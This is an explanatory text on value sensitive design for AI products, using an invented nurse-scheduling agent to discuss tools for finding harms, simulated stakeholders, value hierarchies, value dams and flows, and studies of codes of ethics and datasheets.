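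The team can reject the nurses' wish to give agency staff the least popular nights without a complete moral theory, because the nurses are asking for a benefit at the expense of people who have no say. But it should first ask why they want this. Perhaps the permanent nurses have worked so many nights that they can no longer recover between them. A limit on consecutive nights for everybody would address that without treating agency staff as less important. If the nurses simply want somebody else to have the bad shifts, the team should refuse, explain why and record the disagreement, so that the hospital can see that the developers made a moral choice.

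Sometimes a team finds it hardest to accept a value that counts against its product. In the prayer study, one woman said that using AI might turn prayer into a conversation with someone other than God, an objection that no new feature would answer. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat leaving AI out as a legitimate choice, though they don't rule out AI for prayer. The nurses might likewise say that software should never contact them when they are off duty, however politely it asks. The scheduling team should take that objection to the hospital unchanged, along with an estimate of what it would cost to fill the gaps another way, even though it would probably be tempted to treat the objection as a message design problem and try friendlier wording.

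## Can language models help find the values at stake?

Finding and interviewing nurses, agency staff and patients can take weeks, while a language model can list in seconds the people a scheduling agent might affect. Researchers have tried using models to list possible stakeholders and harms, to role-play stakeholders, and to find values in large collections of real conversations. Most experiments with development teams concern lists of harms, and the team still has to work out which value each harm damages.

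### How AHA! and Farsight list harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool of the same name for people planning an AI system, and tests it on five imaginary products. The user describes the system and chooses possible faults, such as rejecting a qualified person. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggests stakeholders. The tool then writes a short scene for each combination of stakeholder and fault. In one scene, the reader imagines being a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and finishes a sentence that begins "you may be harmed because". Crowdworkers and GPT-3 both complete the scenes.

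GPT-3 and 98 crowdworkers wrote 4,113 answers about the five products, which dealt with hiring, loans, medical diagnosis, social media moderation and toxic emails at work. The researchers judged only 7% of the answers to be nonsensical or not really about a harm, and the crowdworkers had written nearly two-thirds of those. More answers were about harms such as stereotyping when the email system missed toxic messages, and more were about lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly accused somebody.

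For the email system, the crowdworkers and GPT-3 each listed about 14 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and their combined lists had about 19. Buçinca and colleagues take this as a reason to use both. But each source answered every scene three times, so the combined lists drew on six answers per scene. Six answers from GPT-3 alone might also have yielded more kinds of harm than three did, but the researchers did not test this.

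They also showed the lists to nine people with expertise in responsible AI, who had first thought of harms on their own. All nine found plausible harms in the lists that they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten the moderators, whose work is very stressful. But several worried that instead of having to think up harms, they would now have to read through hundreds of them.

AHA! has a more serious gap for a team looking for values. Its grid starts with a system's mistakes, so it can miss harms that occur when the system works as its developers intended, such as the nurse-scheduling agent waking a nurse's family at six in the morning.

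Farsight starts from how people might use a product, and it appears inside the software where developers write prompts for a language model. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, describe three parts:

- A warning symbol shows how many news reports about AI failures resemble the prompt. Farsight measures the resemblance by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
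- A sidebar shows those reports, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has generated.
- An editable tree diagram branches from the product to its uses, then to the stakeholders in each use, and finally to the harms each stakeholder might suffer.

The symbol is at best a rough guide, because a product can harm people in ways that no journalist has reported. For example, journalists are unlikely to write about a nurse who can't relax on her day off.

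The researchers tested Farsight with 42 people at Google, about half of them software engineers. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a second product using either Farsight, a simpler version of it without the tree, or a written guide based on existing resources. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, Farsight users listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Users of the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and users of the written guide listed 0.14 fewer.

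It is unclear how good the additional harms were. Average ratings of likelihood and severity did not change significantly, but the seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, agreed barely more than they would have by chance, with agreement scores of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

The change in how people reasoned is more encouraging. At first, most participants began by considering how the software could fail. One later described this as "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective". After using any of the three aids, more of them began by asking who would use the product and for what. The full version of Farsight had the strongest effect on whether people considered indirect stakeholders and harms that lead to further harms. Because the final task took place in the same session, the experiment can't show whether these habits persist.

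### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Newer tools draw on similar ideas. According to *RiskLens* (2026), ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act, while BLIP collects unwanted consequences of technology from online articles.

People who volunteer to test such tools may already care about responsible AI (RAI), so *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on practitioners who didn't. The researchers first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the fairness section and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task.

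The researchers then built a system that uses language models to write surprising, concrete and severe stories about the kind of product a practitioner works on. In one story, an AI system that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to a lift that few people use. It is the building's accessible lift, and an employee who depends on it is trapped inside for hours.

In a study of 29 practitioners, most with no prior commitment to responsible AI, those who saw such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw plainer model-written stories, and added five times as many new categories of harm. Ratios like these can look large when the comparison group adds very little. The stories could also teach people to look for disasters, whereas many of the scheduling agent's effects are small and repeated. Still, Nahar and colleagues address the fact that many practitioners won't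 read a list of harms, a problem that a longer list can't solve.

All these tools serve individuals, but teams usually assess products together. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people. Participants had help from GPT-4.1 in five of the workshops. Six workshops examined a chatbot companion and four a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. The table shows how many ideas the teams produced.

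| Type of idea | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

Govers and colleagues report that AI assistance produced 48% more ideas for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system. However, the 22% figure matches only the increase in benefits; the total for the kidney system rose by 41%. The number of risks, which matters most to a team looking for harms, rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. The model added much more to the lists of benefits and remedies.

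Expert raters found the AI-assisted ideas about the chatbot more plausible and more likely to come true, but the AI-assisted risks were no more original. They found few differences in quality for the kidney system. The risks people thought of themselves tended to concern society and the long term, while the model's mostly concerned the limits of AI models. There were so few teams that one unusually talkative group could have changed the totals considerably. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so the weak results on kidney allocation may be out of date.

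People's accounts of when they wanted help are less likely to depend on which model the tool used. One participant found an early version that offered ideas unasked "patronising". With the final version, teams generally preferred to think of their own ideas first and consult the model when they got stuck or ran out of time. But one participant noticed that people under time pressure became less critical of its suggestions.

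Participants who assessed the chatbot with AI help were also less anxious about it and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could equally be a bad sign, because a risk assessment shouldn't make people comfortable with a product that may not deserve their trust.

### Asking a model to play a nurse

The scheduling team could also tell a model to answer as a nurse and then interview it. AHA! does something similar by having GPT-3 complete each scene from a stakeholder's point of view. In four of the five test cases, GPT-3's answers covered significantly different types of harm from the crowdworkers'. For example, GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities, while the crowdworkers wrote more about damaged reputations and stereotypes. But most of the crowdworkers were also imagining somebody else's life, so the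 comparison doesn't show which answers were closer to the truth.

Comparisons with real survey answers are more informative. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in American surveys. Its answers reproduced many of the differences between political and social groups. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves reproduced them two weeks later. Simulations that used only demographic details were less accurate.

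This result is impressive, but it gives a product team little reason to skip interviews. The accurate simulations required a long interview with each person, and a team that is already interviewing a nurse for two hours can ask her about the agent directly.

Simulating people from short descriptions can understate how much their views differ. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT rate social groups while playing Americans of different ages, races and political views. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but they varied much less from person to person. The ratings also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or repeated the same prompt months later.

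Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. When a model answered as a member of a group, it often sounded more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members. Its answers were also less varied than the members' answers.

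When a team is trying to find values, the loss of variety matters more than a small error in the average. Some nurses want fewer messages on their days off, while others want the overtime. A model asked to answer as a nurse may produce a reasonable speech about rest and never mention the money. The team can ask for ten nurses who disagree, but it still won't know whether the disagreement it requested exists on the ward. Newer models may imitate groups better than the ones in these studies, but the team still can't learn from them how the agency nurses on one ward feel about a product that those nurses have never discussed in public.

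Mixing simulated and real answers creates another risk. *ECHO* (2025) describes a procedure in which ChatGPT-4 and human participants answer the same multiple-choice questions about harms to stakeholders. A team that copies this should keep the two sets of answers separate so it can see where the model and the people disagree. The safest use of a simulated nurse is probably to find confusing questions before they take up a real nurse's time.

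### Finding values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used records of conversations with the company's model, Claude, to find out which values it expresses. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept 308,210 in which a good answer depended on judgement as well as facts. They then used a Claude model to identify the values in each conversation. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked with grouped results instead of reading individual chats.

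The researchers found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies and grouped them as practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective or personal. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. Others depended on the subject. For example, Claude often emphasised healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice.

In this study, a value is a consideration that appears to influence what the model says, which is different from a value that the product affects. The scheduling agent might write to a nurse, "Thank you for all you do. There is no pressure to accept this shift." The message expresses gratitude and respect for autonomy, but it may interrupt her day off, and the agent will record any refusal in a log that her manager can read. An analysis of the text would find the respect but miss the threat to her rest and privacy. It would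 also miss the patient and the nurse's son, because neither takes part in the conversation.

Huang and colleagues also extracted 2,483 values that users expressed, which are closer to what a product team needs. The scheduling company could use the same technique to look for recurring concerns in nurses' requests. However, nurses write these messages to get a day off, so they will give reasons they expect the agent to accept. The messages also contain details about illness and family life, so the company would need the nurses' permission to analyse them.

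Public comments avoid some of these problems, but only some people write them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used language models to sort Reddit comments into types of AI harm. It warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the results probably underrepresent harms to older people, women and people who don't speak English. It recommends using such an analysis to spot concerns that deserve closer study. That advice seems right for analyses of private conversations too.

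### When the tool's assumptions enter the design

Designers increasingly use chatbots to develop ideas for AI products, whether or not they are looking for values. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) watched 18 designers do this. Each designer chose one value from a list of ten, then had 20 minutes to use tools such as ChatGPT or Claude to invent an AI product that would help designers in their work. The researchers interviewed them afterward.

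The designers noticed possible harms more readily than they could describe success. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to turn their chosen value into anything concrete. One wanted to boost users' creativity but didn't know what that meant for the interface. By contrast, another could tell that a chatbot's suggestions gave users "the appearance of choice without real agency", even though they couldn't explain exactly why. A team may therefore make faster progress by asking what would be wrong with a product than how it could promote autonomy.

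Nobody did the task without AI, so this difference may have little to do with chatbots. The designers also apparently missed problems in their own sketches. One designer who had chosen autonomy drew a system that automatically checks people's designs against company standards, with no visible way to overrule it. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suggest that working with only one value may have kept designers from noticing such conflicts.

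Thirteen designers accepted the chatbot's suggestions early on because they sounded technically competent and mentioned the chosen value. One designer said this "created a false sense that I had thoroughly explored the solution space". Others worried that a chatbot's assumptions would end up in the product. One wondered whether letting ChatGPT make too many design decisions would lead to a system that made too many decisions for its users.

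The researchers see signs of this influence in the designers' most common choice of value, efficiency, which they link to the AI tools that designers use every day. The evidence for that link is thin, because the designers chose their value before they consulted a chatbot, and almost anyone asked to invent something that helps people work would think of efficiency. The similarity between the products is somewhat better evidence, since many of the efficiency sketches showed automated workflows and task lists of the kind that chatbots readily propose.

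Members of the same research group kept AI out of the reflective part of their AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit, the deck of value and harm cards. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues argue that designers who rely too much on AI may hand over to it the most important judgements: which problems deserve attention, which values should guide a design and what harms could follow. They want designers to develop their own ways of reasoning, and fear that a chatbot's answers would introduce hidden assumptions.

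The Farsight experiment is some evidence against a complete ban, because people who had used a model-based tool found more harms when they later worked without it. But they had edited or selected the model's suggestions and explained their thinking aloud to a researcher. A busy engineer who pastes a generated list into a form does neither. For this reason, several experts who tried AHA! wanted teams to think for themselves first. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check.

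The scheduling team could follow that advice by writing its own list of stakeholders and harms before anyone uses a chatbot. It could then ask the model who is missing from the list, and what could go wrong even if the agent works perfectly. If the team marks all of the model's suggestions, it will know which ones nurses have not yet confirmed.

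## How do conflicting values become design requirements?

An engineer can't build from a list of values. The nurse-scheduling team might agree that its agent should respect fairness and autonomy, and still disagree about every feature. The team can use a value hierarchy to break each value down into testable requirements. When people's values conflict, it can use value dams and flows to choose between features based on their reactions.

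### From a value to a requirement

In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described the value hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Schultz-Bergin's textbook chapter *Designing for Values* explains it with van de Poel's example of aviaries for laying hens. The value is animal welfare. The norms include enough living space, nests to lay eggs in, and freedom to scratch and take dust baths. One of the requirements is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen.

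Engineers already turn safety into design requirements. They may start from the norm that a bridge should hold five times its expected load, then choose pillars and steel to meet it. A value hierarchy extends this method to values that have no such standard figure in engineering.

The team first has to decide what a value means. Van de Poel calls this conceptualisation in slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. He distinguishes it from specification, which makes a value precise enough to guide decisions in a particular setting.

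The team then chooses norms. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and together they should be enough to satisfy it. A spacious aviary without nests would meet an appropriate norm for space but still fall short on welfare.

To turn norms into requirements, the team needs facts, in this case research on hens and cage sizes. The norm for living space alone led to four requirements, covering floor area, room at the feeding trough, height and slope. One requirement can also serve two norms. For example, perch size affects both how well hens rest and how much space they have.

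IoF2020 points out that none of these steps is a deduction. Nobody can calculate 450 square centimetres from the idea of animal welfare. A farmer and an animal-rights campaigner could agree on the value and the norm but want very different numbers, and in this case European law settled the number. The hierarchy is useful mainly because it shows people where they disagree. Reading it upwards, from requirements to values, also helps people find requirements that serve no norm, which are either unnecessary or serve a value that nobody has stated.

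### Requirements for the scheduling agent

The team could derive two norms and three requirements from fairness and autonomy.

| Value | Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The agent should share night shifts evenly among the nurses who can work them | 1. Over any 12 weeks, the totals of two such full-time nurses differ by at most three nights, unless one of them asked for more | Compare the totals in the finished rosters |
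| Autonomy | A nurse should be free to refuse work on her day off without explaining herself or suffering for it later | 2. A nurse can block messages for a whole day off, and the agent then sends her none | Block a day, simulate ten gaps and count the messages |
| Autonomy | The same norm | 3. The agent deletes every refusal and reply time when the shift in question begins | Search the database an hour later |

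The first requirement would change the agent considerably by turning part of the lowest-ranked penalty, the one for unevenly spread nights and weekends, into a rule the agent may not break.

Another engineer could start from fairness and derive a different norm and requirement. She might argue that a nurse with a bad back or a baby should work fewer nights than her colleagues. Her norm would be that the agent should consider how hard night shifts are for each nurse, and her requirement might be that the agent grants every exemption the hospital's doctor has approved before it shares out the remaining nights. Under her norm, strict equality is unfair. Both engineers understand the word "fairness", so a better definition won't settle their disagreement. The team should discuss both norms with the nurses before writing code for either.

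Writing out requirements can also make a conflict smaller. To share same-day requests evenly, the agent has to remember whom it has asked, which seems to clash with the third requirement. But it only needs to keep a count of the messages it has sent to each nurse. It can delete its records of how she replied and how long she took.

### Removing what some people can't accept

In the value dams and flows method, the team starts with a set of possible features and removes the dams, which are features that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose. From the remaining features, it prioritizes the flows, which are those that many people want. A few strong objections therefore outweigh a lot of mild approval, which makes sense if the objectors would lose much more than anyone else would gain.

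Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a rule of thumb of about 7 to 10% as the smallest percentage that should count, but they describe the choice of threshold as an open research question.

Friedman and Hendry's book *Value Sensitive Design* (2019) describes how Jessica Miller and colleagues used the method in 2007 on CodeCOOP, a system that let engineers at a large software company share code and answer one another's questions. Some engineers contributed code, some asked questions and others reused what they found, so they risked different things. For example, someone who asked a silly question under her own name could damage her reputation, but anonymous replies might be harder to trust.

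The book recommends asking people how one feature affects one value, rather than asking them to balance two such values in the abstract, for instance by setting a slider between reputation and trust. An engineer could rate from 1 to 5 how strongly she agrees that she would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply. Miller's team used this kind of data to remove some options and rank the others. They applied the method to both CodeCOOP's features and the company's rules for using it, which was sensible because a rule about who may see a question can protect an engineer's reputation as well as software can.

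In the same book, Janet Davis compares CodeCOOP with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge at work. BlueReach's designers had treated reputation mainly as a reason for people to contribute. Researchers found only after a disappointing launch that worries about reputation were keeping people from using it. CodeCOOP's designers had looked into such worries before building the system, and its launch went well. The two systems may have differed in other ways that affected their success, so the comparison supports the method only modestly.

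### Eight ways to protect a heart device

Researchers showed in 2008 that someone with cheap homemade equipment could change the settings of one model of implanted defibrillator or make it give the patient a large shock. A password would improve security by preventing this, but it could reduce safety by locking out doctors at an unfamiliar hospital in an emergency.

For *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues showed mock-ups of eight systems to patients at a Boston clinic. They analysed interviews with 13 patients, whose average age was 68. Nine had pacemakers and four had defibrillators. Eleven gave usable ratings, and the table shows how many liked, disliked or would choose each system.

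| System | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo of a password | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks strangers' access while the patient wears it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same wristband, which also calls for help and warns of strong magnets | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The same wristband with an extra function the patient suggests | 0 | 4 | 1 |
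| Implant that opens access when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body to get access | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With only 11 patients, a threshold of 7 to 10% gives each one almost a veto. Each system except the last had at least two patients (18%) who disliked it. If a dislike counts as a strong objection, the ordinary method would have removed seven of the eight systems and kept only the last, which just three patients liked.

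Denning and colleagues therefore looked instead for a set of systems that would suit different people. They began with the staff device, which nobody disliked, and added the wristband that calls for help. Seven of the 11 patients liked at least one of these two. They then added the ultraviolet tattoo, despite its poor ratings, because the two patients who liked it liked neither of the others. The implant that detects emergencies had better ratings, but it appealed mostly to the same patients as the staff device. Nine patients liked at least one of the three chosen systems, and the other two didn't like any of the eight.

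The researchers kept three systems and left out five. Their study was exploratory and used mock-ups, and they acknowledge that the sample was too small for definitive statistics. But it shows better than a large survey could why a team should ask people the reasons for their ratings. One patient said that, because she was Jewish, a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp to her, so no change to the barcode tattoo would have helped. Others disliked the implant that detects emergencies because it would open access without telling them, which a sound or vibration could fix. Both objections look the same in a table of ratings, but the first is a reason to drop a feature and the second is a reason to change it.

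A dam can also limit a feature instead of banning it. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), which applies value sensitive design to chatbots, gives thresholds on features as an example. Nurses who would strongly object to daily messages from the agent might accept two a month, and the team could write that number into a requirement.

### An invented survey on the ward

Suppose the scheduling team asks all 32 ward nurses and three agency nurses about four features. The team uses the 10% threshold, so a feature counts as a dam if at least four nurses strongly object to it. The method sets no percentage for a flow, so the team decides that more than half must want the feature. The numbers in the table are invented.

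| Feature | Want it | Strongly object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse can block all messages on a day off | 28 (80%) | 1 (3%) | Flow |
| The agent first asks the nurses who usually reply fastest | 8 (23%) | 12 (34%) | Dam |
| Everyone can see how many nights each nurse has worked | 15 (43%) | 2 (6%) | Neither |
| Agency nurses hear about a gap only after every ward nurse has refused | 24 (69%) | 3 (9%) | Flow |

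The first two results are easy to accept and agree with the value hierarchy, because the first feature is the same as the second requirement, and the agent couldn't rank nurses by speed if it deleted their reply times. The third feature is optional, and the team could ask the two objectors whether they would still object if the app left out names.

The fourth result should worry the team for two reasons. Three objections would have been enough to make the feature a dam if the threshold had been 7%, and the three objectors are the only agency nurses in the survey. If the team applies the threshold to each group separately, the objection rate among agency nurses is 100%, and the team would drop the feature.

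A low threshold can also protect people whose objections are unfair. If four ward nurses strongly objected to letting agency nurses request days off, the method would remove a feature that makes the agent fairer, so someone still has to judge whether an objection should count. Nobody asked the patients either, and they might be less willing to let nurses block every message.

### When two values still conflict

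If many nurses block their messages on the same weekend, the ward may be short of staff. The table compares five ways of handling this conflict between nurses' rest and patients' safety.

| Approach | What the agent would do | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Trade one value against the other | Message a nurse on her day off whenever the gap is serious enough to outweigh the interruption | The loss is small and reversible, and the people who lose also gain something |
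| Set a minimum for each | Keep every shift at a safe staffing level, and disturb nobody on more than two days off a month | Serious harm begins below a certain level, and the design can normally meet both minimums |
| Redesign so that both are served | Message only nurses who have agreed to be on call that day for extra pay | The team has time to look for an alternative, and the cost doesn't simply move to somebody else |
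| Leave the choice to users | Let each nurse decide when to block messages | The choice mainly affects the person who makes it, and she can refuse without penalty |
| Do not build the feature | Send no messages, and leave same-day gaps to the head nurse | Every version does serious harm, or the people who would bear it reject it, and there is a tolerable alternative |

A team should usually try to redesign first. Friedman and Hendry prefer the term "value tension" to "trade-off" because designers who think in trade-offs tend to look for solutions that sacrifice one value. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts van de Poel's example of the sea defences of the Oosterschelde, an estuary in the Netherlands. The original plan was to dam off the estuary completely. Fishermen, environmental groups and people who enjoyed water sports objected because the saltwater ecosystem would have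 disappeared. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protects the land and keeps the water salty.

Alexei Czeskis and colleagues interviewed nine teenagers and their parents about phone apps that report what a teenager is doing. The participants' views depended on the situation, and they were much more worried about sharing a teenager's mood than her location. The researchers concluded that an app should protect such information strongly in ordinary life but release it at once in an emergency. However, a redesign that serves two values can still damage a third. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a computer network with no internet connection, which is good for privacy and security but may be impractical for anyone who needs access from elsewhere.

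Trading one value against another is hardest to defend when one group gains and another loses. One newspaper introduced a computer system that let editors open reporters' drafts without the reporters' permission or knowledge. When the reporters found out, some began hiding their drafts in files with obscure names, which partly undid the editors' new access.

Minimums protect people better than trade-offs do, because a large gain for one group can't justify pushing another below its minimum. But minimums work only if the design can meet all of them. During a flu outbreak, the scheduling agent might have to choose between an unsafe shift and a third interrupted day off. The team should decide in advance which minimum it would break in such a case and who must approve that.

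Leaving the choice to users can create new problems, even if it seems the most respectful option. Denning and colleagues list several reasons against offering patients a choice of security systems. Emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had, hospitals would have to buy equipment and train people for all of them, and some patients would find the choice stressful. On the ward, nurses who block their messages leave more requests for those who don't. If the head nurse can see who blocks messages, nurses may not feel free to do so.

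Not building a feature has drawbacks too, since the head nurse would probably go back to phoning people at home. Friedman and Hendry suggest a milder version, pausing when no design resolves a tension reasonably well to see whether better ideas or changed circumstances help. The scheduling company could release the agent without same-day messages and return to the question a year later. Pausing is harder when a competitor already offers the feature.

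People can support the same design for different reasons. Friedman and Hendry mention a system that runs household appliances when demand for electricity is low, which could please both people who want to save money and people who want to save energy. Similarly, the nurses may want paid on-call days so they can rest, and the staffing office may want them because they cost less than agency staff.

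Friedman and Hendry hold the designer ultimately responsible for how a team resolves value tensions. That seems like too much responsibility for designers at a software company that sells to hospitals. They are responsible for showing the hospital and the nurses whom each option would affect and how, and for refusing options they consider wrong. The hospital is accountable for the risk to its patients, and the nurses should have a say in how much of their free time the hospital can claim.

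### What a number leaves out

To trade rest against safety, the team needs to decide how many interrupted days off are as bad as one shift that is a nurse short. Many philosophers would say this question has no correct answer, because the two values have no common unit.

One argument for this view is based on the effect of a small improvement. Suppose the team can't say whether a roster with more interruptions or one with more gaps is better. If the two were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to either, such as paying each nurse one euro more, would make it the better roster. But hardly anyone would think the extra euro settled the question. So the rosters don't seem to be equal, even though neither is clearly better.

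The scheduling agent ranks its penalties in a strict order, with staff shortages ahead of unfairness, so it needs no exchange rate between the two. This ranking implies an extreme judgement that even a tiny reduction in shortages justifies any amount of unfairness. The agent also squares the shortfalls, which sets an exchange rate within the first penalty by making one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total. The engineers made moral judgements in both cases, although the code looks like ordinary optimisation.

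Formal weighting methods still depend on people's judgements about which values matter most, but they make those judgements visible. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) reports growing support for the "best worst method", in which people pick the most and least important criteria and compare the others with those two. The method relies on expert opinion, and some researchers worry that it may overlook or misrepresent what individual users want.

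The objection is a strong argument against giving a product a single ethics score, but a weaker one against making decisions at all. People choose careers and homes without a common unit for comparing them, and a team can set minimums or remove unacceptable features without one. If the team does use weights, it should check whether reasonable changes to them would change its decision, because a roster that ranks first only when a day off is worth exactly 0.3 of a nurse would be hard to defend to the ward.

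Turning a single value into a metric also loses part of its meaning. An aviary can provide 450 square centimetres per hen and still be miserable for the hens. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a paper on algorithms that assign pupils to schools, cites research by Voida and colleagues on the tension that arises when a system implements a value differently from how its users understand it. The scheduling agent's limit on differences in night shifts counts Christmas Eve and an ordinary Tuesday as one night each, though few nurses would consider them equal.

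An optimiser makes this worse because it satisfies a rule in whatever way adds the least penalty. Once the agent has to even out the nights, it may give more weekends to nurses who have already worked their share of nights, because uneven weekends still rank last among its penalties. The roster would pass every test but could feel less fair than before.

Some values may be impossible to write as requirements. A nurse may want the head nurse to trust her when she says she is too tired to come in, and no feature can guarantee that. The team can at least avoid making trust harder, for example by deleting records of refused shifts. It should also keep the norm next to the requirement in its planning documents and ask the nurses every few months whether the night shifts feel fair. If the nurses find them unfair even though the system meets the requirement, the team should change the requirement.

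## Do these exercises change what gets built?

The scheduling team could write a requirement that its agent delete nurses' reply times and still release a version that keeps them. Whether a value exercise has worked therefore depends on what counts as success. The list below gives five possible outcomes, roughly in order of difficulty, using the reply times as an example.

1. People notice a value. An engineer realises that stored reply times could count against nurses who answer slowly.
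2. They discuss it. She raises the problem at a team meeting.
3. They change a requirement. The team writes down that the agent must delete reply times when the shift begins.
4. They ship a different product. The version that hospitals receive really does delete them.
5. The people affected fare better. Nurses stop keeping their phones by the bed on days off.

Each outcome depends on more people than the one before. The engineer can notice the problem alone, but she can't change a requirement without her colleagues or help the nurses without the hospital's cooperation. Even a well-meant change can fail to help them. A head nurse who no longer has reply times might judge her staff from memory, which could be worse for the nurses she dislikes.

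Success early in the list is therefore weak evidence of success later. For example, the students in Vienna listed serious harms and then chose to invest anyway.

### Reading a code of ethics

The simplest intervention is to give engineers a document. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

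Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of difficult situations and chose between two actions, or said they were unsure. The researchers adapted several of these from questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. In one situation, based on a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and its rival Uber, the developer could copy code to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office.

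The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company description.

This is a good reason not to expect much from circulating a code, but the experiment can't show that codes have no effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared a detailed ethical message with a vague one. The sample was also fairly small. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. A gap that size can easily appear by chance among so many comparisons, and McNamara and colleagues were right to correct for this, but they could also have missed a real effect of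 that size. Some experiments in other fields have found that people make fewer unethical decisions when they have a code.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, which is not one of the five outcomes. It also didn't test whether they would notice a dilemma themselves, because each description already spelled out the dilemma.

One unplanned result was more promising. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less when their software detected a test. None of the 19 said they would write software to evade a test, while students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to. Students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, so those who remembered it may already have cared more about such things. Still, the result gives some support to showing developers news reports about similar failures, as Farsight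 does.

### Documents that describe the data

A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and explains who collected the data, how, from whom and why. Machine learning engineers often train models on data that somebody else collected, so a datasheet may be their only source for these facts. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) examined whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems.

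Boyd gave 23 engineers, including eight students, a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software that would detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd also gave them 171 photographs, chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, received a datasheet as well.

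Participants had about 25 minutes to plan what they would do, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd didn't tell them the study was about ethics. In an interview afterwards, they answered general questions about their plans, then a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of those seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. One engineer read the whole datasheet but at first joked about much of it, saying "No, no, really don't care" about whether the data could identify people. The engineer then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

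The difference is encouraging but uncertain. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The datasheet also stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them might not have consented, so the test partly measured whether engineers would read a warning and repeat it. But three of the six issues the datasheet prompted came up while engineers were reading technical passages, such as how the collectors had selected the images, so the plain facts seem to have helped too.

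By the end of the interview, all but one of the 23 engineers had named an ethical issue. Most of those without a datasheet evidently knew enough to identify one but didn't think to, or didn't consider it part of the task. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about ethical issues during development could help a good deal.

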